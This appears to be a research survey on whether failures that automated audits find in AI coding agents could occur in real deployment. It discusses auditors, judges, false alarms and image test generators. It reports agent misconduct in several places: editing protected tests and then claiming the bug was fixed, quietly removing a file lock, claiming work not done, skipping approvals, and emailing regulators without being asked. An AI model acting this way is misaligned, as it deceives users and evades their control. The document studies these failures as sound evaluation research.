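# Judging whether automatically discovered AI agent failures could occur in real deployment

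## What it means for a discovered failure to be possible in deployment

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, usually by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A coding agent such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot reads a project's files, edits them, runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the code works) and reports back to the developer. Companies want to know how an agent misbehaves before they release it, but people cannot invent and read enough test conversations by hand, so researchers have automated the search for failures. The model or agent under test is the *target*. An *auditor*, usually another language model, invents the test situation and plays the user, the tools or both. A *judge*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides from the transcript whether the target failed.

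Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool of this kind, Petri, in 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction in plain language. The auditor then makes a plan, writes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), defines synthetic tools, and makes up the results when the target calls them. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. The judge scores each transcript for behaviors such as deception so that researchers can read the worst ones. Anthropic's announcement describes individual positive findings as leads that "warrant further investigation". But according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), AI laboratories and outside evaluators increasingly rely on automated audits before release, and the findings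 go directly into system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models.

Suppose one of these audits produces the following report. A user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and tells it not to modify the tests. One test keeps failing. The agent edits the test file, the test passes, and the agent says the bug is fixed. The judge records a failure.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes audits very close to this one. In five Petri scenarios, with ten audits each, the auditor set up a debugging task with an impossible test and explicitly asked the target to leave the tests alone. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) similarly modifies existing programming benchmarks so that the unit tests contradict the written specification. A developer who receives a report of a failure found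 this way has to work out whether the agent would fail the same way when working for a customer.

### Three conditions

The report is evidence about deployment if three things hold:

1. The situation can arise, i.e. some real user could end up with this code, this test and this instruction.
2. The simulated tools and files behaved as real ones would have.
3. The verdict is right, i.e. what the agent did really was a failure.

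If any of these is false, the finding is a *search artifact*, an apparent failure that exists only because of how the search, the simulation or the judge works.

There is decent evidence that each part of the situation can arise. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 GitHub issues filed against AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, a developer had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then claimed to have undone a change that was still there. Tests that correct code cannot pass also occur without anyone planting them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. In one, an agent asked for more tests wrote one that wrongly expected the year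 1961 where the function returned 1936. Agents also edit tests often in real projects, and more than other contributors do, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found. These studies do not show how often ignored prohibitions, wrong tests and edited tests occur together in one session.

The simulation is a separate worry, because a standard Petri audit may contain no working code, and the auditor writes the shell output itself. Suppose the agent makes a correct fix and the auditor, following its seed, reports that the test still fails. On a real machine the test would have passed, and the agent would have had no reason to open the test file. Smaller errors also matter, such as a file whose contents change between two readings. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an auditor took over real coding sessions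 midway and wrote the later user messages and tool results. The target still sometimes noticed the simulation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". A target that suspects a test may also change its behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Dish* removes part of the problem by running Petri audits against the real Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, so that the system prompt and tools are the production ones, although the auditor still plays the user.

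In the running example, the agent edited a test file it had been told to leave alone, but an edit to a test file shows very little on its own. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment on four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, because the task asked for new tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a narrower rule for tampering. Its grader flags a rewritten test only if the new version accepts behaviour that the reference solution would reject, or if the rewrite makes the check ineffective. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 analysis of real sessions, makes much the same distinction. It counts adding a missing required field to a test's sample data as repair, but not deleting the assertion that failed. By that standard, an agent that corrected an impossible test might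 have helped the developer if it had not been told to leave the tests alone.

Lim and Neo measured how much such an instruction can matter. In one scenario, the agent has to edit a file but gets a read-only error. Three models each bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. An agent could mistake the error for a broken permission and try to fix it, so Lim and Neo repeated the runs with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely. The judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 of 100 runs, including one in which the agent unlocked the file, then reread the rule and left the file's contents unchanged. Misreading the error doesn't explain all of the original runs, though. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that the file was deliberately locked, removed the lock,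 and didn't tell the user.

Judges also make simpler mistakes. Tang and colleagues had a language model extract failures from their sessions, then had a second pass check each claim against its evidence. The sessions and tools were real, so two of the three conditions held automatically, but only 53.9% of the claims survived the check. The rest were wrong or unsupported, most often because the model claimed the agent had not done something that it may have done outside the log.

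### Valid, realistic and likely

Asking "Could this happen?" tends to conflate three properties of a test input. An input is *valid* if it belongs to the domain the system is meant to handle, so that a right response exists. It is *realistic* if it looks like something from real use. It is *likely* if it occurs in deployment with appreciable frequency.

The standard definition of validity comes from work on image classifiers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define an input as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the domain. They rely on human judgment because neural networks don't reject invalid inputs. Ordinary software can check its own preconditions, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number. A neural network accepts any input of the right shape, so an animal classifier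 given a picture of a car will return the name of an animal.

Imagine that a veterinary clinic runs such a classifier on photographs from its clients. Each property can then occur without the other two:

- *Valid only.* A photograph of a dog after heavy digital alteration. Anyone can see that it is a dog, but it looks like nothing a camera would take, and no client will send it. (Riccio and Tonella use a similar picture to separate validity from realism.)
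- *Realistic only.* A sharp photograph of a vintage car. It looks like a real photograph because it is one, no animal label fits it, and the clinic hardly ever receives such a thing.
- *Likely only.* A black frame from a phone with a finger over the lens. Clients send these every week. There is nothing in them to label, and someone sorting real photographs from computer-made images could easily put them in the wrong pile.

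A test can have all three properties and still mislead if its expected answer is wrong. Some of the test generators that Riccio and Tonella studied altered a picture of the digit 5 until the classifier changed its answer. In one case the classifier answered 1 and the human assessors agreed, so the test counted a correct answer as a failure. Tests of coding agents can have the same problem. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues point out in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* that any real deployment will include reports of bugs that someone has already fixed, where the right response is to change nothing. A test that assumes every bug report needs a patch would penalise an agent for correctly leaving the code unchanged.

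The definition transfers badly to agents because a long transcript has no single label. When the impossible test keeps failing, the agent could acceptably stop and explain why, fix what it can and report the remaining failure, or ask for permission to correct the test. Kissane and colleagues allowed up to 60 turns per audit, and a session of that length contains many such choices. What counts as right late in the session depends on what the agent did earlier, so the target partly creates its own "input". Experts also agree less about how an agent should behave than about how to label a digit. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 failure records for Tang and colleagues agreed on the severity of the damage 71% of the time and on the cause 65% of the time. In Lim and Neo's study, an annotator disagreed with the judge in three of ten cases about whether an agent had overstepped when it edited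 files while answering a question. The edits changed only comments or documentation, which the annotator accepted even though the written rubric did not allow it.

For agents, the best available requirement is probably a weaker one, that some right response existed at the point where the judge found fault and that competent reviewers can tell it from a wrong one. An audit fails this requirement if it orders the agent to make the test pass, rules out every way of doing so, and also forbids it to stop or ask, because no right response is left. Unrealistic audits can easily meet the requirement. For example, the right response was clear enough when Anthropic used Petri to place models inside fictional companies whose "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, though some models still tried to report it to outsiders.

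### The deployment failure rate

Likelihood needs a number. Let x be a situation, p(x) the share of deployment sessions in which it arises, and P(failure | x) the probability that the agent fails when it does. The second term is a probability because the same agent can act differently in two runs of the same situation. Then:

**deployment failure rate = Σₓ p(x) · P(failure | x)**

with the sum running over all situations. An automated search looks for an x with a high second factor and reports it. The report gives no information about p(x).

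A failure that happens almost every time its situation arises can still be rare in deployment. To use invented numbers, if the impossible test with its prohibition arises in one session per million and the agent edits the test 90% of the time, there are 0.9 failures per million sessions. If an everyday situation arises in one session per hundred and the agent fails in it 2% of the time, there are 200. A search that ranks situations by how reliably the agent fails in them will put the impossible test first. An *on-distribution failure* is a failure in a situation whose p(x) is not negligible.

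x has to mean a class of situations, because no two long transcripts are identical and the probability of any exact transcript is practically zero. The class can be wide and common, such as "debugging with a failing test", or narrow and presumably rare, such as "debugging a plotting library with a test that cannot pass and an order not to touch it". The search selected its example because the agent failed there, so the failure rate across the wide class is usually lower. Multiplying the frequency of the wide class by the failure rate of the narrow one will therefore overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot.

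Published figures often estimate only one of the two factors, or neither. Lim and Neo's rates, which range from 1% to 94% depending on the scenario and the model, estimate P(failure | x). Their sampling was not designed to estimate p(x). They spread their 100 starting sessions across repositories (separate code projects) because a simple random sample would have taken about 30 from a single one. Tang and colleagues found that agents broke an explicit constraint in 38% of misalignment episodes, but this is a share of recorded failures, not of all sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates the combined effect of the two factors directly, by counting misbehaviour in real sessions. It puts severe cases at around 2% of sessions for each of two behaviours, and notes that a rate like this means a large number of incidents when agents write so much code.

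The formula also ignores how much harm each failure does. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues validated, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. A developer can account for this by multiplying each term of the sum by the harm involved, in which case a small p(x) is not enough reason to dismiss a finding.

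### Ordinary users, attackers and future uses

The source of p(x) depends on whom the developer is worried about. For ordinary users, it comes from usage. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, describes sampled GitHub Copilot traces from June 2026 that cover 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. With access to the contents of that many records, a company could estimate how often a user forbids changes to the tests while a test is failing. Even a situation that occurs in one in a million sessions should appear about 13 times. Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents also concern ordinary users, since their study covers unintended harm during benign use and excludes malicious use.

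An attacker chooses x. Rarity in past traffic is then no defence, and the sum over usage gives way to a worst case:

**worst case = max P(failure | x), over every x the attacker can produce**

Generators that perturb individual pixels produce pictures that real cameras hardly ever would, so Riccio and Tonella regard these tools as more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Such a picture can matter little to a team concerned with ordinary photographs but be a serious finding for one concerned with sabotage.

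For the coding agent, the check depends on who can write the text the agent reads, not on traffic statistics. A stranger who can file a bug report or propose a change to a public project controls some of that text, and could well submit a test that no correct code passes. The stranger normally cannot write the developer's messages or the system prompt. If the agent edits the test only when the system prompt has been tampered with, the stranger cannot cause the failure, although an insider with access to the configuration might.

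It is harder to estimate how often a situation will arise in a use that does not exist yet. Tang and colleagues describe their data as a snapshot of a fast-changing practice and warn against treating it as a stable distribution. Broken constraints made up 49% of failures in command-line sessions and 32% in sessions inside a code editor, so a shift between those two ways of working could by itself change which failures are common. If a company plans an agent that maintains software overnight with nobody available to answer questions, past data cannot establish how often it will meet an impossible test. The company can consider which tools the agent will have, who will write its instructions, and whether anyone checks the tests first. This can help it judge whether a situation is plausible, but not calculate the situation's probability in deployment, p(x).

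### Two ways to be wrong

A developer who sorts through audit findings can dismiss a real failure as an artifact, or spend effort on a failure that cannot happen.

Whether a transcript looks staged is a poor guide to whether the failure it shows could occur in deployment. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, both from real use, and asked it which one was the test. It tended to pick the conversations that involved harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Discarding whatever looks like a test would therefore throw out real harmful cases more readily than harmless ones. Such mistakes could be serious, since Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 incidents as high or critical in severity.

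Working on a failure that is only an artifact of the audit wastes engineering time, and the fix can cause new problems. If a company trains its agent never to touch test files because an auditor's simulated shell kept returning a false error, the agent gets worse at writing tests.

For any given check, a stricter standard of proof reduces wasted effort but misses more real failures. Tang and colleagues deliberately favoured precision over completeness, which makes sense for describing common failures. A developer who faces an attacker, or a failure that could destroy data, has more reason to accept false alarms.

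## How automated search produces failures that deployment would not

An automated search repeatedly proposes a situation, runs the target in it, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next situation. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that works this way on chat models and tool-using agents. The system tallies tests and failures for each of twelve categories of risk, such as hallucination. Before most rounds, it draws a random number for every category from a distribution that shifts upward as recorded failures accumulate, then tests the category with the highest number. An auditor model writes the test with recent results in view, the target responds, and a judge model's verdict is added to the tally. In one run of 99 rounds, the system first tested each of the 12 categories once and found no failures. It found its first failure in round 13, and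 58 of the 87 rounds after those first 12 tested only two categories.

The tally records the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. If the judge regularly mistakes harmless answers in one category for failures, the system will return to that category as often as if the target were really weak there.

### Where artifacts enter the loop

The simplest case is a search over images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) studied three generators of test images. One of them, DeepXplore, starts from a real image of a digit and runs several classifiers on it. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the disagreement between the classifiers and the number of active neurons, changes the pixels to raise both, and repeats. Running the target introduces no artifacts, because the target is the actual classifier and there is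 no environment to simulate. Revision can introduce them, because after enough steps the image may no longer show a digit. DeepXplore allows only certain kinds of change, such as brightening the picture or covering part of it, but this doesn't always keep the digit recognisable. Scoring can then produce false failures, because the program counts any disagreement as an error by one of the classifiers, even if the image has no right label.

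A prompt search rewrites a harmful request, or appends text to it, until the target complies. Some methods swap fragments of the appended text one at a time and end up with gibberish that no ordinary user would type. The starting request can also be harmless, in which case an answer isn't a failure, however reliably the search obtains it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found, for example, one for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

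Scoring errors can also produce false failures. The red-teaming tool described in *Agentic Security* (2026) counted many attacks as successful because it found a harmful phrase in the responses, but most of those responses were refusals that quoted the phrase.

A language-model auditor can go wrong in more ways because it also invents the target's surroundings. When Anthropic revised the seed instructions for Petri, it found that vague instructions often led the auditor to invent implausible details, and that more background information helped. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving an auditor a generator of realistic user messages. The simulated users behaved less oddly, but the audits as a whole were no more realistic, because the structure of the story and the harmful scenario still revealed them as tests.

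When the auditor revises its tests, it can push them towards requests that nobody could satisfy. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a system for testing conversational agents that rates each test's difficulty from 1 to 10, starts at 5.5, and raises the difficulty when the agent does well. The more difficult tests differ in how ambiguous they are and how they combine constraints. In one, a simulated customer asked a travel agent for something impossible, and the agent correctly explained why it couldn't be done. A judge that looked only at whether the customer got the trip would have recorded a failure. Komoravolu and Mrini use the same model to write the test and judge the conversation, because they say the judge needs to know what the test was for. This is reasonable, but if the model mistakes an impossible request for a possible one when it writes the test, it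 will probably make the same mistake when it judges the conversation.

### A score with no validity term

Suppose a tester draws images at random from a collection of real handwritten digits. Almost every test is valid, and the only artifacts are the occasional bad scan and whatever mistakes the judge makes on normal images. A search is different because it looks for the highest score it can reach:

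**what the search maximises: S(x), over every x the program can produce**

**what the developer wants: S(x), over valid x only**

Most possible grids of pixels don't depict anything, so a program that can change any pixel has far more ways to leave the domain than to stay in it. It will leave whenever images outside the domain score higher. This is likely to happen often with a score like DeepXplore's, which rewards disagreement between classifiers, because training classifiers on the same digits does little to make them agree about images that look like none of those digits.

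Measures of test thoroughness have the same defect. Developers of ordinary software often use coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The counterpart for a neural network is the share of neurons whose output passes some threshold on at least one test. Dola and colleagues separated valid from invalid tests using a density model, which is fitted to normal data and scores how probable a new input is. They then compared the coverage of the two groups for eight networks, three test generators and four coverage measures. The invalid tests had equal or higher coverage in 72% of comparisons.

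That figure includes DeepConcolic, a generator that produced no valid tests, so its third of the comparisons went to the invalid tests by default. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 58%. Invalid tests matched or beat valid ones in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but in only about a third for DLFuzz, perhaps because DLFuzz limits how far a test can move from the original image. Still, invalid tests can clearly inflate coverage. In one example, adding them to a set of valid DeepXplore tests raised the share of a small network's neurons that were activated from 69% to 81%. Because a neural network has no separate part for rejecting bad input, invalid tests count toward coverage when they activate the same neurons that process real digits.

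Dola and colleagues eliminated the invalid tests by adding a density term to the search's score. There is no equally simple fix for agents, where scenarios usually leave the domain by becoming more extreme. Using real system prompts, tools and code makes audits more realistic, but Anthropic found that when a scenario is sufficiently high-stakes or implausible, the task itself becomes the main obstacle to realism.

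### Why most reports can be wrong

Even with valid tests and an accurate judge, most reported failures can be false if true failures are rare. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 scenarios and the target fails in 10 of them. If the judge catches 90% of the true failures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will on average report 9 true failures and about 100 false ones.

| | Scenarios | Reported as failures |
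|---|---|---|
| Target really failed | 10 | 9 |
| Target did not fail | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of about 109 reports are right, or roughly 8%. In general, if π is the share of scenarios with a true failure:

**share of reports that are right = π · (catch rate) / [π · (catch rate) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)]**

The false-alarm rate matters most when π is small. According to *Agentic Security*, simple scorers that search for telltale phrases catch about 90% of successful attacks but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. In the same 10,000 scenarios, such a scorer would flag about 3,000 harmless responses along with the 9 true failures.

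The judge in the table also inflates the overall failure rate, labeling about 1.1% of scenarios as failures, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Judge errors can also mislead a developer who only wants to compare two agents. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

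A good search can improve these odds by making true failures more common among the scenarios it tries. If 500 of the 10,000 scenarios contained true failures, about 83% of the reports would be right. But this assumes that the judge still wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, and someone has to check that on the transcripts the search produced. Lim and Neo checked ten runs by hand for each of their three judges, and they say that this can reveal a badly miscalibrated judge but can't tightly limit its error rate. Ten correct verdicts in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%. It takes roughly 300 in a row to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

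### Picking the worst of many attempts

The table applies to searches that make one attempt per scenario. Many searches make several and keep the one with the highest score. That score reflects both how badly the target behaved and any error by the judge, so the top attempt out of many is likely to be one where the judge overstated the harm.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published attack that made 392 attempts per request and needed only one success. They point out that an event with a 1% chance on each attempt will occur at least once in 98% of such searches. The same applies to false alarms, so this procedure could report failures on nearly every request, even for a target that never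 misbehaves. In practice a judge's errors cluster, so some requests would yield many false alarms and others none.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor against a judge of this kind. The target was a flight-booking agent with 20 rules. Code checked 16, and during training a language model helped to judge the other four, such as whether the agent had obtained explicit confirmation. Ordinary customer scenarios without a trained auditor produced 28 flags per 100 conversations, while trained auditors produced more than 1,000. About 80% of those flags concerned three rules, all among the four that the language model helped to judge.

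Many of these flags were wrong. People who labelled 207 instances found violations in 20% of them, while the judge flagged 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four real violations. For one rule, the number of flags rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a check in code confirmed none of them. The auditor had apparently learned to trigger false flags from the judge. It had also learned something useful, since trained auditors still exposed violations of up to 55% of the rules when code did all the scoring, compared with 5% for a fixed set of tests.

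*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports similar problems in attacks on chat models. For its dataset, people labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, looked strongest in one comparison but came last after a correction for false alarms. People's harm ratings also did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed.

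The near-chance result doesn't measure these judges' accuracy on ordinary responses, because every response in the dataset had already passed one judge. It is still relevant to a developer reading a list of reported failures, since everything on that list has also passed a judge.

Requiring a second judge to agree would help less than the error rates in the table suggest, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If the two judges made independent errors at those rates, the second would cut the 100 false reports to about one and keep 8 of the 9 true ones. But when *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected responses that every other judge had got wrong, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

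Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement more directly by having seven models score the same 76 stored prompts and responses from one target, Kimi K2.6. The failure rate ranged from 0%, reported by two of the judges, to 5.5%, a difference of only about four cases. When the search was adaptive and GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. Each judge's verdicts steered a separate search, so the judges saw different tests, and the gap reflects both how strict they were and how they steered the search.

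In a further check, six models reviewed 282 verdicts from one search and agreed with 98.9% of them. This agreement makes it unlikely that the original judge was erratic. It is weaker evidence that the judge was right, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often shared their errors.

Evaluators can often inspect what an agent actually did to the files or the application. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 computer tasks. A hard-coded check of the final state agreed with people on 113 of them, while a language model that read the agent's record agreed on 95. The language model could see only part of the terminal and had to guess at the rest. A final-state check isn't available in a standard Petri audit, because the audit's tools are simulated.

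### More attempts or more realistic ones

Selecting the highest-scoring attempt also affects which situations a developer sees. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tested this by running Petri audits in two ways with roughly the same amount of compute. In one, the auditor had 235 turns instead of the usual 30 and could return to earlier points and try other branches. In the other, it followed a single 30-turn branch but drafted and revised several versions of each action, then used the most realistic one. The main measure was the realism win rate, which is how often a judge comparing a test transcript with a real one picks the test transcript as real. A perfectly realistic audit would score about 50%.

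The extra branches were better at finding bad behaviour. On all three targets, the worst branch scored as more concerning than the audit with revised actions, but it was far less realistic. Even the most realistic branch was less realistic than the audit with revised actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, that branch had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for revised actions. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was no more realistic than an ordinary short audit, within the margin of error. Length may explain part of this, since the selected branches had three to five times as many words as the short audits.

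Some failures became more common when the audits were more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a user in the standard audits announced a harmful purpose, but in the realistic audits it more often went along with harm that came up gradually in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, and skipped approval steps that the more realistic system prompts had introduced. A developer who used the whole budget on extra branches might therefore collect dramatic failures that rarely happen and miss some that are more likely.

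### When a strange test reveals an ordinary weakness

A strange scenario can still be informative, because the weakness it exposes may not depend on the strange parts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof" even when its success rates mean little. Suppose an audit of a coding agent includes a fictional company, an angry message from a manager, a test that keeps failing, and an order not to modify the tests, and the agent edits the test anyway. The agent may tend to ignore such orders when a task is going badly, in which case it would do the same for real users even without an angry manager.

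A developer can check whether a failure could occur in deployment by simplifying the scenario that produced it. Suppose an agent edits a failing test in a scenario that includes a fictional company and an angry message. The developer removes the company and runs the scenario several more times. If the agent still edits the test about as often, the developer leaves the company out and removes the message next, continuing until any further removal would end the failure. If only the failing test and the order given to the agent remain, ordinary sessions can trigger the failure. If the failure also needs a test that no correct code can pass, the developer has to estimate how often such tests occur. If it needs a file whose contents change for no reason between two readings, it is probably an artifact of the search.

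Removing elements of a scenario to find what causes a failure can mislead in a few ways. Removing an element can change what the right response is. Without the order, editing a faulty test might be a legitimate repair, so someone has to judge the simplified case afresh. Two elements can also have the same effect. If either an angry manager or a tight deadline is enough to make the agent cut corners, removing only one changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that pressure is irrelevant. Finally, a drop from nine failures in ten runs to six in ten could easily be due to chance.

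Chouldechova and colleagues ran a large-scale version of this test. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had succeeded on 88% of requests to a Llama 2 model. They sent the plain requests without any attack, 50 times each with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The attack was therefore mostly unnecessary, although the two studies used different judges. Repetition seems to have mattered much more, since a single plain request had succeeded only 31% of the time in the earlier study. Some of the 83% may also be false alarms, because each of the 50 attempts gives the judge another chance to wrongly count a response as a success.

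*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of analysis part of the search. Its system stores each weakness with the condition that enables it and the evidence that would refute that explanation. Every ten rounds, a separate model reviews the record, partly to catch successes that exploit the scoring. Without this reviewer, the success rate during the search hardly changed (72.5% instead of 74.0%), but success on new cases fell by 17.8 percentage points. A search's success rate is evidently a poor guide to whether its findings hold elsewhere. Patching the enabling conditions lowered the success rate on one benchmark by 41 points, which suggests that many of the stored explanations were correct.

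A failure that disappears when the scenario is simplified could still occur in deployment. In the standard Petri audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* traces these steps to a combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down, and no human the agent could reach. That combination never arose in the realistic audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the channels it had been given. But it could arise at a real company, where an agent working unattended overnight might well have nobody to ask.

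## How often generated tests turn out to be invalid

Researchers have measured invalid tests most carefully for image classifiers, because they can show each generated picture to a few people and ask what it depicts. The share of a generator's pictures judged invalid ranged from none to all, depending on the study. Some of that spread reflects real differences between generators, and the rest comes from who or what judged the pictures and how the researchers counted pictures that people disagreed about. For AI agents, there are useful audits of benchmarks, but very few measurements of how often scenarios produced by an automated search are invalid.

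### Image generators

In 2021, Dola and colleagues ran the three generators described in the previous section against eight classifiers, four for handwritten digits and four for photographs of house numbers. A density model classified the generated images as valid or invalid. It rejected 42% on average, and 73–100% in the worst cases. The results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. The model rejected over 90% of the images in which DeepXplore covered part of a handwritten digit with a patch, but under 1% of those in which it scattered tiny black rectangles over the digit. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests, which raises the average.

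Riccio and Tonella also had people judge the validity of images from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers a generative model uses to produce an image, and DeepJanus changes the curves in a vector drawing of a digit. Each generator produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, always starting from a 5. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 images from the "pizza" class of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two paid online workers looked at each image and either chose a class or said it belonged to none. In all, 220 people took part.

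Two automated validators accepted 84% of the images overall. People judged as valid about 96% of the handwritten digits, 81% of the house numbers, and 60% to 100% of the pizza pictures, depending on the generator. House numbers are probably harder because the photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and can be difficult to read.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, got much worse results from one of the same generators. They gave DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Sinvad 100 random starting images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs taken through a car's windshield. Two volunteers judged each generated image, and a third settled any disagreement. The volunteers judged 48% of Sinvad's digits invalid, along with all 100 of its driving images, which were extremely blurred.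 For DLFuzz and three variants of DeepXplore, they judged between 0% and 25% invalid. Their judgments of the driving images were partly about realism, since they had to decide whether a camera was likely to capture such a scene as well as whether a driver could steer by it.

Newer image models have not solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built the same search around three kinds of generative model: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. The search starts from a picture the classifier gets right and makes 25 slight variations of the numbers the model generates it from. It keeps the variations that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer, recombines and alters them, and repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake or 250 rounds have passed.

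In total, 364 people judged the resulting images, with two people judging each image. The share judged valid ranged from 23% for a diffusion model drawing house numbers to 100% for some sets of teddy bear and pizza images. Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger alterations produced more invalid images. They think one reason is that they limited the search to keep the underlying numbers within the range that occurred in training.

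*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) extends this idea by keeping the generator closer to typical images. Human assessors accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits without the restriction and 80% at the best setting. The samples are small (11 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 63%), but the improvement is large. Tightening the restriction too far makes the images less varied, so they may expose fewer kinds of failure.

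### Valid images with the wrong expected answer

A valid image can still have the wrong expected answer. For example, both the classifier and the human assessors read the altered 5 as a 1. An image has *label preservation* if its original answer still holds, and researchers measure this only on images that people consider valid.

Among the valid house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study, only 38% kept their label. Most of the reported misclassifications were therefore not the errors they appeared to be, though a few may have been errors of another kind, for example if the classifier answered 1 where people saw a 3. DeepXplore's valid images kept their label in 79% of cases but Sinvad's in only 9%, even though people recognised 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers. Valid handwritten digits kept their label more often. The rate was over 90% for DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepJanus, and 54%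 and 58% for the two generators that use generative models.

This weakness of generative models makes sense because the search stops when the classifier's answer changes. A generator that can redraw the whole picture can cause that change by drawing a different digit, which the classifier then labels correctly. A generator that can only add faint noise cannot draw a different digit.

We can follow reported errors through both checks using Maryam and colleagues' results. The table sums their counts across all three kinds of model and both sizes of alteration.

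| Images | Reported errors | Valid | Valid and kept the label | Share of reports that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 338 | 203 | 103 | 30% |
| House numbers | 379 | 132 | 54 | 14% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 351 | 173 | 84 | 24% |
| Teddy bears | 371 | 320 | 149 | 40% |
| Pizzas | 380 | 349 | 244 | 64% |
| Total | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 | 35% |

About a third of the reported errors were genuine. Removing the invalid images would raise that share only to 54%, because nearly half of the valid images had the wrong expected answer. A validator that checks only whether an image looks like a digit cannot catch wrong expected answers.

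### Why the published rates conflict

Three of the studies ran DLFuzz on handwritten digits, so it is the easiest generator to compare across studies. The table gives the share of DLFuzz's images that each validator accepted. Later studies call Dola and colleagues' main density model DAIV.

| Validator | Dola and colleagues | Riccio and Tonella | Zhang, Keung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 54–64% for three classifiers, over 99% for a fourth | 37% | 26% |
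| SelfOracle, a model similar to DAIV | – | 85% | – |
| PixelCNN++, another density model | 0% | – | 0% |
| DeepSVDD, which measures distance from real images | – | – | 91% |
| DeepKNN, which also measures distance | – | – | 85% |
| People | – | 100% | 92% |

The figures in the last column are all for the same 100 images, yet DLFuzz's invalidity rate ranges from 8% to 100% across validators. A published rate therefore depends on the validator as well as the generator.

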